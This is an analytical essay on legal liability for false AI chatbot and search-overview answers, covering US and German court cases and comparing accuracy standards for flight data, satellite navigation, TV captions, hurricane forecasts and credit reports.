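### The radio host and the chatbot

In the Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for damages, claiming that ChatGPT had defamed him. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the American law professor Eric Goldman, a journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group with ties to Walters. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl was suspicious and knew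 within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters lost on three grounds. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read the warnings, and knew that the model's information predated the lawsuit he was asking about. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted under questioning that the false statement had caused him no loss.

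The court treated Walters as a public figure, so American law required him to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, and Walters did not challenge this. He also failed the easier test of negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

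Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer could not operate a language model without facing liability for its errors, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk".

The court was right about negligence. Newspaper editors know that their papers will print mistakes, but knowing this doesn't make each mistake negligent. Strict liability wouldn't necessarily make it impossible to operate a chatbot, however, just as it doesn't stop companies from bottling lemonade. The developer would have to pay for the harm the chatbot's errors caused, and whether it could afford to would depend on how many people sued and for how much.

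Walters might also have won on negligence if he had named a precaution that OpenAI failed to take. For example, OpenAI could perhaps have made ChatGPT decline to summarise any lawsuit filed after its training data ended. Walters would have had to show that this was practical and that a reasonable developer would have done it.

Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by its industry's practices, because a market leader more or less sets the standard and so will usually meet it, while smaller firms with less money may not. Negligence law partly addresses this problem through the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two American tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings, because neither had a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A claimant could use the same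 reasoning against an AI company that ignored an inexpensive, tested way of catching doubtful answers.

### What the Munich court decided

LG München I (2026), the judgment of Munich's Regional Court I of 28 May, concerned two related publishers that sell books and magazines. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to the name of their online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion could get an overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and ties to dubious firms. The publishers had no connection with those firms. The first source the overview listed, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers.

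Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. Another overview with much the same content appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

Under the German rule that the court applied, a judge can order anyone to stop interfering with another person's rights, whether or not they are at fault. German courts have made an exception for search engines, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, by treating them as "indirect" interferers, which have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation.

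Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, defended this exception in 2018. It excused search engines on the ground that they could hardly check every page they list, since they have no contact with the people who wrote them. It also justified the exception by arguing that nobody could make sensible use of the internet without search engines, so a duty that threatened their existence would harm everyone.

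The Munich court held that neither part applies to AI Overviews. Google may be unable to investigate every web page, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it summarised. People also don't need overviews to find their way around the internet, because they can use ordinary links. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the court found that they had neither explained nor substantiated this.

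The court's point about checking is convincing for this overview, because a comparison with the sources would have revealed that the first one was about someone else. It is less convincing for an overview that accurately repeats a false accusation from a web page, because the summary would match its source. But the victim could then sue the page's author. The publishers had no such author to sue, because Google's software was the first to make the false connection, and the court gave this as a further reason for holding Google responsible.

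Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared AI overviews to newspaper front pages, where a publisher is liable for a false statement that makes sense on its own, even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and check each link.

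The court treated the system's unpredictability as a reason to order Google never to repeat the false statements, although a provider might argue that changing answers make such an order impossible to obey. By the time of the judgment, Google was showing different overviews for the same search, and these even included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had given no binding promise to stop and couldn't rule out that the false statements would return.

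Google can comply with the order, if necessary by showing no overviews for searches about these publishers. The court threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but German courts impose such fines only for culpable breaches. So a company that blocked the statements and tested hundreds of rewordings would have a good defence if one still appeared.

*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, objects that holding providers responsible for every generated answer could lead them to remove too much. This is a real risk, because the Munich court required Google to show that its damaging factual claims were true and did not accept anonymous customer reviews as proof. A fraudulent shop could use the same rule to get accurate warnings removed from overviews, although people would still find the reviews among the links.

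### Why the two rulings can both stand

Walters sought damages under a law that required fault, so the Georgia court could hold that knowing about errors isn't negligence. The publishers sought an order making Google stop, which didn't require fault, so the Munich court could act without deciding whether Google had been negligent. Walters wouldn't have had to prove carelessness or financial loss to get such an order against OpenAI from a German court. The publishers would have needed evidence of fault to win damages in Georgia, though Google's handling of their complaints might have provided some. An order like Munich's would have been harder to get there, because the constitutional protection of free speech makes American judges reluctant to forbid statements in advance.

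The two courts seem to disagree about warnings. OpenAI's disclaimers helped it win, and Goldman observes that there is little point in bringing this kind of case if such disclaimers can defeat a defamation claim. The Munich court did not count users' supposed knowledge of AI in Google's favour. The facts explain some of the difference, since Riehl was a sceptical journalist who never believed the accusation, while anyone might come across an overview. But an American court would create a real conflict if it applied the Georgia reasoning to an ordinary user who read the disclaimer and believed the answer anyway, as experiments suggest many people would.

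Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that Google is arguing in a federal case in Illinois that ordinary users would not take overviews as fact because they come with disclaimers. The argument is awkward because Google presents overviews as a quick way to get answers.

### After someone has reported the mistake

Providers can't foresee every false statement their systems will make about people, but an error is much harder to call unavoidable once someone has reported it. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a German doctor who learned on 28 August 2026 that Google's AI Mode was attributing another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. He complained the same day, but Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also failed.

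On 24 September, the Regional Court in Aachen ordered Google to stop. It followed the Munich court's reasoning and added that Google could easily have discovered that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That check may not be reliable in general, because a chatbot can also accept an unfounded objection. But a person could have compared the two professors' details in a few minutes, and Google's refusal to act was not due to the difficulty of the task.

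Notice may matter even more in the United States, where public figures must prove what the defendant knew. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 answers that he says its AI tools gave about him between August and October 2025, including false accusations of rape and a conviction for assault. According to the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), he first complained publicly about Google's chatbot in December 2023, and Google's legal department received two more letters from him in the weeks before the first of the 22 answers.

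The court refused on 24 July to dismiss the case, which falls far short of a finding of liability. At this stage a Delaware judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. The court also didn't know whether the letters had identified any of the false statements he is suing over, and a letter about one false accusation doesn't prove that Google knew of another.

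Some of Starbuck's evidence is odd because it comes from the chatbot itself. He says its output stated that it had sent falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 people. Google replied that he could hardly rely on a system that, by his own account, routinely produces false statements about him. He also says the chatbot's output stated that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. Claims Journal reports that Judge Meghan Adams called this theory "sensational" but declined to rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is poor evidence, and Google's internal records on how it handled the complaints should be far more informative.

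A federal judge in Illinois let part of another defamation suit over AI Overviews proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the author James Keene filed an amended complaint in October. He alleges, but has not yet proved, that overviews described him as serving a life sentence and that false claims continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong.

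### A clinic, a perfume maker and the appeals

Aesthetify, a German clinic, argued that its chatbot's errors were unavoidable. The two doctors who run it, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, offer cosmetic treatments but have no specialist qualification. In April 2025, the chatbot told users three times that they were specialists, twice giving them titles that don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued for an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court in Hamm granted on 12 May 2026.

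The clinic said that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its developers had trained it only on accurate material from the clinic, and that nobody could have foreseen the answers. The court held that the chatbot was a tool and that its answers were the clinic's own conduct. It added that the clinic would have lost even if it were liable only for errors it could reasonably have prevented. Patients choosing a cosmetic doctor were obviously likely to ask about qualifications, and health businesses must meet especially strict standards. The error was also easy to prevent. After the association complained, the clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer such questions neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist.

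A company can filter one known mistake much more easily than thousands of possible ones, so an easy repair doesn't by itself prove that the error was easy to prevent. The court's argument works because this question was so predictable. If the chatbot had invented a criminal record for Dr. Nick in reply to a question about parking, the clinic could have argued more convincingly that it couldn't have foreseen the error. The clinic might still have lost, since the court's main ground did not depend on foresight.

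*The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) compares the Hamm ruling with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a British Columbia tribunal. The airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, although another page of the airline's website said he couldn't. The tribunal awarded him damages because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. So a provider can lose under a fault standard too, especially when the right answer is on its own website.

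A Berlin court took a more favourable view of Google on 1 June 2026. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes the case, in which a perfume maker objected to overviews that recommended cheaper "scent twins" of its products. The court held that users would see the overviews as search results, not as Google's own advertising, and noted that every statement linked to a matching result. SKW Schwarz's lawyers think this is compatible with the Munich ruling, where the overview contained claims that its sources did not. The Berlin case was also about trademark use, so the court didn't have to decide who is liable for a false statement.

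These German rulings may be overturned on appeal. Google said it would appeal against the Munich decision (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Because that decision was an interim injunction, an appeal could go to the higher court in Munich but no further unless the publishers also bring a full lawsuit. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so the Hamm case may be the first to get a ruling there. That ruling would concern misleading advertising, however, and might leave questions about defamation open.

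### Flight charts and a mushroom guide

American courts ruled on faulty information products long before language models existed. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals case, concerned a chart for pilots landing at Las Vegas, made by Jeppesen, the leading publisher of flight charts. An airliner had crashed on its approach there in 1964, killing everyone on board. The numbers on the chart were correct, but it showed the route from above and from the side in two drawings that appeared to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. The court treated the chart as a defective product because the chart was meant to let pilots take in the information at a glance.

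The same court went further in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a case about a cargo plane that hit a mountain in Alaska. Jeppesen argued that its chart merely depicted a landing procedure the government had designed. The court upheld Jeppesen's liability because a manufacturer is liable for defects in what others supply to it, even if it has taken all possible care. Jeppesen had no power to change the procedure itself, but the court noted that it could spot errors in government procedures and ask for corrections.

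In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court reached the opposite result for a book. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. It compared a flight chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. It also warned that strict liability might deter authors and publishers from sharing knowledge. The court found no negligence either, because a publisher has no general duty to check its authors' facts.

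The court treated charts and books differently because people use a chart as a technical tool, while a book expresses ideas, whose free circulation the law protects. It didn't rely on the difficulty of the task, though identifying mushrooms may be harder than drawing a chart. The stakes don't explain the distinction either, since a mistake in a chart or a mushroom guide can be fatal. The comparison is slightly unfair to the mushroom hunters, who were using their guide much as a pilot uses a chart.

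An AI answer about wild mushrooms looks more like the encyclopedia than the chart. But Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia, whereas an answer service writes its own text. The judges also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce. That could cover a program that miscalculates a drug dose, and a claimant might try to extend it to a chatbot that gives the wrong dose in a sentence.

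### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes manufacturers pay, without proof of fault, for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover damage to a reputation or the loss of a vote. A shopkeeper wrongly described as a fraudster in an overview, or a voter who misses a deadline because of an error in one, would have to rely on other laws.

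Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so strict liability doesn't cover the contents of an e-book or media file.

The EU's Court of Justice had already made a similar distinction in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat aches by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

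A provider whose chatbot recommended the same treatment would compare its answer to the newspaper column. The injured user would reply that the software itself had malfunctioned, since its purpose was to turn reliable sources into reliable answers. This reply seems strongest where a program calculates a result, such as an insulin dose, from the user's own data. It is much weaker where a chatbot accurately repeats a mistaken web page. The directive doesn't settle the cases in between, such as a chatbot that misreads a correct page, so courts will have to decide them.

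The claimant must also show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts are to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and what its particular users need. A product isn't defective just because someone later sells a better one. The list isn't exhaustive and doesn't mention whether the manufacturer could have avoided the danger, so providers may still try to argue that nobody can expect a language model to be perfect.

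Manufacturers escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence resembles the plea that errors are unavoidable, but it does not cover a defect that people knew about and could not prevent. AI companies have warned users about hallucinations for years, so they can't easily argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

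An English judge addressed this difference in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under the old directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when doctors knew that some donated blood was infected but had no test to identify it. The judge held that the defence did not apply, because the risk was known even though nobody could detect the infection in a particular bag. He also held that whether the authority could have avoided the infections was irrelevant to whether the blood was defective. Another English judge disagreed on that second point in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, and thought a court could sometimes consider whether a risk was avoidable.

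The defence also requires manufacturers to keep up with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not just with normal industry practice, as the Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). A market leader therefore can't rely on its own practices to set the standard, as Goldman fears it could in an American negligence case. Under the new directive, the relevant period continues for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that keeps updating its chatbot would have to take account of research published after the launch.

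Providers can't use a disclaimer to exclude this liability either. An AI system's complexity may even help the claimant. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that it caused the injury, the claimant need only show that the defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

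## How standards are set for charts, navigation signals, captions and credit reports

Courts usually judge an error after it has hurt someone, but regulators can decide beforehand how reliable a service must be. In aviation, they base the standard on the harm an error could do, however hard the work is. The American rules on live television captions, by contrast, allow more mistakes where the work is harder.

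### Aeronautical data

Charts and flight computers depend on thousands of figures, such as the position of a runway's end or the height of a mast. A surveyor measures each one, and a national office, a chart publisher and a database company may all handle it before it reaches a pilot. Anyone along the way could mistype it, and a faulty computer could corrupt it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, has rules on data integrity. EUROCONTROL, which helps coordinate European air traffic, reproduces ICAO's definition of integrity as the degree of assurance that a value has not changed since someone recorded it or made an authorised correction. Integrity is different from accuracy. If a surveyor records a 100-metre mast as 90 metres and everyone copies the figure faithfully, the figure has perfect integrity but is inaccurate,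 and a pilot may still hit the mast.

ICAO sorts data into three classes by how dangerous it would be to use a corrupted value. It used to set a maximum probability of corruption for each class.

| Class | Chance that a corrupted value would put the flight at severe risk | Former limit on corruption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 | Boundary of a region of airspace |
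| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 | Position of a radio beacon on an air route |
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million | Position of the start of a runway |

ICAO now describes the duties in words. *Integrity of aeronautical data*, a glossary entry from the Brazilian aviation agency ANAC, quotes the 2013 edition of the rules. For routine data, the checks must avoid corruption. For essential data, they must assure that corruption does not occur at any stage. For critical data, the provider must also analyse the whole system for possible faults and fully mitigate their effects. An industry standard for navigation data still uses numbered integrity levels. EUROCAE (2025), the European body that publishes the standard, announced a revision that adds a level called "2B – Basic".

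The old limit for critical data would have been almost impossible to test by counting errors. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a provider would have had to check about 300 million values without finding one corrupted. Providers rely on safeguards instead. For example, a computer can calculate a short code from a set of figures and recalculate it after each transfer to detect changes. With a 32-bit code, a random alteration would go undetected about once in 4.3 billion times. If someone mistyped a figure before the computer first calculated the code, this check wouldn't detect the mistake.

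The difficulty of a survey doesn't affect how its data is classified. A runway in a Himalayan valley is harder to survey than one in the Netherlands, but the position of the runway threshold is critical data in both places. Where the original survey wasn't accurate enough, ICAO has told states to mark the published coordinates with an asterisk so that users know.

These rules are only a limited guide to how regulators treat hard tasks, because computers are very good at copying numbers. ICAO could require near-perfect copying without forcing anyone to stop publishing charts.

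### Being unavailable and being wrong

Satellite navigation is a better test, because the signals sometimes can't meet the standard. ICAO sets four requirements for them. Accuracy is how close the reported position is to the true one at least 95% of the time. Integrity, which has a broader meaning here than it does for stored data, is how far a pilot can trust the position, including whether the system warns the pilot in time when something is wrong. Continuity is the chance that the service will keep working through an operation that has already begun. Availability is the share of time in which the service meets the other three requirements.

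Countries copy these requirements into their own rules. The Philippine aviation authority, for example, applies them to the satellites, any supporting equipment and a fault-free receiver together (CAAP, 2020). The table gives ICAO's limits for cruising flight and two kinds of runway approach.

| Requirement | Cruising | Approach with basic vertical guidance | Category I precision approach |
|---|---|---|---|
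| Horizontal accuracy | 3.7 km | 16 m | 16 m |
| Vertical accuracy | None set | 20 m | 4 to 6 m |
| Chance of misleading information | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1 in 5 million per approach | 1 in 5 million per approach |
| Time allowed to warn the pilot | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Chance of losing the service | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | 1 in 125,000 in any 15 seconds | 1 in 125,000 in any 15 seconds |
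| Availability | 99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% |

An aircraft's indicated position is misleading if it is wrong by more than a set distance, called the alert limit, and the pilot gets no warning within the time allowed. For an approach with basic vertical guidance, the vertical alert limit is 50 metres. An aircraft cruising at 10,000 metres has room for a larger error and more time to notice it.

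GPS can't meet these limits without further checks. ICAO's rules allow a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour that a satellite's ranging signal will be badly wrong without an alert within ten seconds. That is a hundred times the limit on misleading information for cruising flight, although a bad signal from one satellite doesn't always produce a bad position.

One way to check satellite navigation during approaches is to place ground stations at precisely known positions. Each station compares its true position with the satellite signals, and a central computer works out corrections and how large the remaining errors could be. Another satellite broadcasts the results. The aircraft's receiver uses them to calculate a protection level, a distance that the position error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is greater than the alert limit, the receiver stops offering the approach. The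 pilot can then climb away, use a different navigation aid or fly to another airport.

This is a form of abstention, and ICAO allows a lot of it. At the minimum availability of 99%, the service can be unusable 1% of the time, which is 50,000 times the permitted chance of misleading information on an approach. At 99.999% availability, the share of time is still 50 times that chance. The service can also be lost partway through an approach. An approach lasting two and a half minutes contains ten 15-second periods, so the limit on such losses allows one in about 12,500 approaches, or 400 times as often as misleading information. A share of time isn't strictly comparable with a chance per approach, but the differences are too large for that to matter.

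ICAO tolerates outages because pilots can respond to them. A pilot who knows before take-off that the service will be down can carry enough fuel to reach another airport. Losing the service in cloud near the ground is more dangerous, so the limit on interruptions is stricter than the limit on outages. But a pilot whose instruments show a false position has no reason to break off the approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes a similar judgment about radio and data links between pilots and controllers. Its *Appendix 1 to GM 10 SKPI*, a table for rating the severity of failures, includes a comment that undetected corruption of a link should be treated as at least as serious as losing it completely.

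The argument holds only if the pilot has a safe alternative. If the only airport within range had no other navigation aid, an outage could be as deadly as a false position. ICAO partly allows for this by giving a range of availability levels, so that a state can require a higher level where traffic is heavy or other aids are scarce.

When the task gets harder, the service stops more often, but the limit on misleading information stays the same. Solar storms, for example, disturb the upper atmosphere and delay satellite signals unpredictably. During the storms of late October 2003, pilots could not use the American system WAAS for approaches with vertical guidance for about 15 hours on one day and 11 on the next.

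### Live and pre-recorded captions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires American broadcasters to caption most television programmes for viewers who are deaf or hard of hearing. For years it expected competition to keep caption quality up. Viewers sent in hundreds of complaints, and one set of examples included "sun certainties" for "some uncertainties" and "climb togglist" for "climatologist". In *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014), the FCC concluded that market incentives hadn't worked and adopted four standards. Captions must be accurate, keep pace with the speech, run to the end of the programme and not block anything important on the screen.

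The same standards apply to all programmes, but the FCC enforces them differently. For pre-recorded programmes, it accepts only trivial (*de minimis*) errors. Captioners can read through their work before broadcast, and CBS told the FCC that both its captioning agency and its own staff did so. Captioning companies and viewers' groups suggested accuracy rates from 99.8% to 100%, but the FCC declined to set one. eCFR's *Closed captioning of televised video programming*, the text of the rule as of July 2026, lists the factors the FCC considers instead, including the reason for the error, whether it continued, whether viewers could still follow the programme and how quickly the broadcaster acted to prevent a repeat.

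For live programmes, the FCC also considers how well the captions conveyed the programme overall and what was technically feasible. A live captioner types or repeats the words as people speak, with almost no chance to correct a mistake, and panellists may talk over each other. The FCC accepted that perfect live captions "may be impossible, using today's technologies". It also accepted a short delay but set no limit, although a group of captioners from Oregon thought a good captioner could keep the delay under six seconds.

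Some of this reasoning is about blame. The FCC asks why a mistake happened and what the broadcaster did about it, and the answers can excuse the broadcaster even though the captions are still hard to follow. The rest justifies accepting imperfect captions. The National Association of Broadcasters warned that local stations facing large fines might drop live programmes, including breaking news and emergency weather reports. Broadcasters had an obvious interest in saying so, but if a station did replace a live storm report with a captioned film, deaf and hearing viewers would both be worse off.

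The FCC tries to stop broadcasters from creating the difficulty themselves. Captioning a pre-recorded programme live as it airs is cheaper than preparing the captions in advance, but it produces more errors. The FCC said that live captioning might not meet the standard for pre-recorded programmes, and it expects broadcasters to use it only when necessary. But the exceptions are broad. A programmer following the FCC's recommended practices may caption a recording live if, in its "commercially reasonable judgment", the programme was finished too late or delivered late. Some late deliveries are nobody's fault, but others result from a schedule the programmer chose.

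The FCC also treats a programme recorded less than 24 hours before broadcast as live. This looks too generous, because 23 hours is plenty of time to correct an hour of captions. The FCC did agree, however, that captioners should use that time for editing where they can.

Cost can exempt a broadcaster from captioning entirely. Broadcasters needn't spend more than 2% of a channel's gross revenue on captions, and a channel with revenue below $3 million a year needn't pay for any. Others can apply for an exemption if captioning would involve "significant difficulty or expense". These rules protect small channels, but may leave their deaf viewers without captions.

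The 99% accuracy figure for live captions comes from a worked example in the recommended practices, with 70 errors in 7,000 words. It is not an FCC limit, though people sometimes take it for one. Captioning companies that follow these practices set their own minimum. At 150 words a minute, 99% accuracy would mean an error every 40 seconds on average. The measure counts a misspelled adjective and a missing "not" as one error each, even though the missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a safety warning.

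Deaf people's organisations wanted a numerical standard for live captions. *FCC Seeks Comment on Petition Filed Pertaining To Live Closed Captioning Quality* (2019), a law firm's alert, describes their petition, which asked the FCC to investigate live captions and then make new rules. TDI, one of the petitioners, explains that they wanted measures of acceptable quality and guidance on captions produced by speech-recognition software. In reply, the broadcasters noted that the FCC had rejected such measures in 2014 because comparing thousands of hours of live captions with a numerical standard would be too burdensome (NAB, 2019).

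That objection is about the difficulty of measuring captions, not of producing them. It is probably weaker now, because speech-recognition software can transcribe a recording cheaply and flag likely errors for a person to check. A regulator could also sample a few hours from each channel. The rule still had no numerical limit in July 2026. The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026), an order issued in August, reduced the paperwork for some channels but left their captioning duties unchanged.

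A viewer who gets bad captions can complain to the FCC or the television company within 60 days. The company generally has to investigate and reply within 30 days. If the problems form a pattern, the FCC can demand a plan to fix them and, if that fails, impose fines. The FCC's captioning rule gives viewers no right to sue, so someone who misses part of a storm warning may get an explanation and perhaps better captions next time, but no compensation under the rule.

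### The hurricane cone

The National Hurricane Center, part of the American weather service, has no minimum accuracy to meet before it publishes a forecast. To show how wrong its forecasts could be, it also publishes a picture known as the cone, which shows where the centre of a storm will probably go over the next five days.

The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains how the staff draw the cone. They predict the position of the storm's centre at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, and draw a circle around each position. Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors for that time over the previous five years. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out along the track. In 2026, the radius for Atlantic storms was 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours, 95 (176 km) at three days and 200 (370 km) at five.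 For the eastern and central Pacific, the five-day radius was 138 nautical miles (256 km), because the Center's errors there had been smaller.

The National Hurricane Center bases the width of its forecast cone on its past errors, so it can't narrow the cone just by sounding more confident. It reports that the Atlantic cone for 2026 was about 4% to 8% smaller than the 2025 cone because the errors came from a new set of years. Better forecasts will shrink the cone over time, but so will a few years of unusually predictable storms. The Center also publishes its past errors, so outsiders can check whether the cone is the right size.

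The cone's width shows how difficult forecasting has been on average and, as PreventionWeb points out, doesn't depend on how predictable a particular storm is. A hurricane drifting in weak winds gets the same circles as one on a steady path, although the Center may be much less sure where the drifting one will go. An answer service that reported the same average error rate for every answer would have a similar fault.

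Many people also misunderstand the cone. Its circles are designed so that about a third of storm positions fall outside them, but Robbie Berg of the Hurricane Center said that people were surprised when a storm left the cone. They may have taken its edge as the boundary of the danger, though wind, rain and flooding can reach far beyond the storm's centre. Giving the one-third figure in small print doesn't help a family who decide they are safe because their house is just outside the line.

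In 2026, the National Hurricane Center tested a new version of its forecast cone alongside the old one. The new version uses ellipses, which allow errors in a storm's speed and direction to differ in size. The Center bases the axes on the 90th percentile of each kind of error and expects the storm to be inside each ellipse 90% of the time. The actual rate depends on how the Center combines the errors. If each axis equalled the 90th percentile, and the two kinds of error were independent and normally distributed, an ellipse would contain only about 74% of positions. The Center could check its 90% figure by counting how often storms fall inside the ellipses.

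A cone covering 90% of storm positions would be wider for the same forecast, which may lead more people to prepare for storms that miss them. The current, narrower cone excludes more people who will be hit. Choosing between them requires deciding which mistake is worse, as it does with a cancer classifier.

Publishing an uncertain hurricane forecast is easier to defend than offering an uncertain aircraft landing signal, because people on the coast would otherwise know even less. The National Hurricane Center still limits how far ahead it forecasts, and until 2003 its public track forecasts stopped at three days.

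People harmed by a bad forecast can rarely recover damages from the American government. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), a federal appeals court overturned an award to the families of fishermen who had drowned in a storm off Cape Cod. The weather service had failed to repair a buoy that supplied data for its forecasts. The court held that the law protected the government from lawsuits over such policy choices.

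### Credit reports

Credit reports are closer to the case of the shopkeeper falsely described as a fraudster in a search overview. Lenders pay for the reports, but the person described bears much of the harm from a mistake. A lender may refuse a mortgage because the applicant's file contains a stranger's unpaid debt, even if the applicant never asked for the report or agreed to any risk of error.

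Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, American credit agencies must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This is a fault standard, despite the words "maximum possible accuracy", so anyone claiming damages has to show that the agency's procedures were not reasonable. Matching records to people is difficult when many share a name, and even an agency with good procedures will make some mistakes.

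The Federal Trade Commission measured errors in credit reports in a study published in 2013. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three main agencies and dispute anything that looked wrong. The result depends heavily on what counts as an error.

| What happened | Share of the 1,001 people |
|---|---|
| They found at least one possible error that could matter | 26% |
| An agency changed at least one report after a dispute | 21% |
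| A credit score changed | 13% |
| A score rose enough to put them in a better risk category | 5% |

The 5% figure is the most relevant to someone applying for a loan, because a better category can mean a lower interest rate. At that rate, ten million out of 200 million people would have had such an error in at least one report. The study is old and may not describe today's files. Agencies could also have wrongly rejected some disputes or accepted others without much checking, so the 21% isn't an exact measure of real errors.

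The Act also gives people a right to correction, whether or not the agency was careless. Anyone can dispute an entry free of charge, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate and delete anything it can't verify. Congress made the agency bear the consequences when a disputed fact is hard to check. An agency that can't find out whether a debt is real has to stop reporting it, even if there is a fair chance that it is.

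This right is weaker in practice, because the agency judges complaints about its own report. In a 2015 follow-up study, the Commission contacted 121 people from the original group whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Nearly 70% still believed at least some of the disputed information was wrong. Some of them may have been mistaken, but they had no quick way to get an independent decision.

In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez after a TransUnion report flagged his name as a possible match for one on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Telling apart everyone with a common name is hard, but TransUnion could easily have ruled out many false matches by comparing dates of birth. In a case that later reached the Supreme Court, a jury found that the company had wilfully failed to follow reasonable procedures.

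The Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limited who could collect damages. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of their reports to businesses during the period in question. The court held that the other 6,332 had not suffered the concrete harm required to sue over the alerts in federal court, although they could still have disputed any alerts they knew about.

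### Four points of comparison

The five regimes differ in what determines the standard, whether difficulty changes it, what happens when a provider can't meet it, and what someone harmed by an error can do.

| Service | What determines the standard | Effect of difficulty | If the provider can't meet it | What a harmed person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeronautical data | Danger of using a corrupted value | None | Correct the data or mark the shortfall | Sue where national law allows, as in the flight-chart cases |
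| Satellite navigation | Danger at that stage of the flight | More outages, but no more tolerance of false positions | Warn the pilot and withdraw the service | Sue where national law allows |
| Captions | Equal access for deaf viewers | More tolerance of errors in live programmes | Broadcast anyway and keep errors to a minimum | Complain, but not sue under the rule |
| Hurricane tracks | No minimum; past errors set the size of the cone | A wider cone | Publish the forecast with its likely error | Usually nothing |
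| Credit reports | What reasonable procedures can achieve | Less liability for damages, but the same duty to correct | Correct or delete the entry | Dispute the entry, and sue if the procedures were unreasonable |

These differences depend less on the stakes than on whether people are safer without the information. A hurricane forecast can affect more lives than a landing signal, yet only the landing signal has a strict limit. A pilot who loses the signal can usually climb away, so ICAO can insist on withdrawing it. A deaf viewer whose captions go blank during a tornado warning has nothing safer to rely on, and a town in a hurricane's path gains nothing from having no forecast. This fits the threshold formula, in which a poor alternative lowers the threshold.

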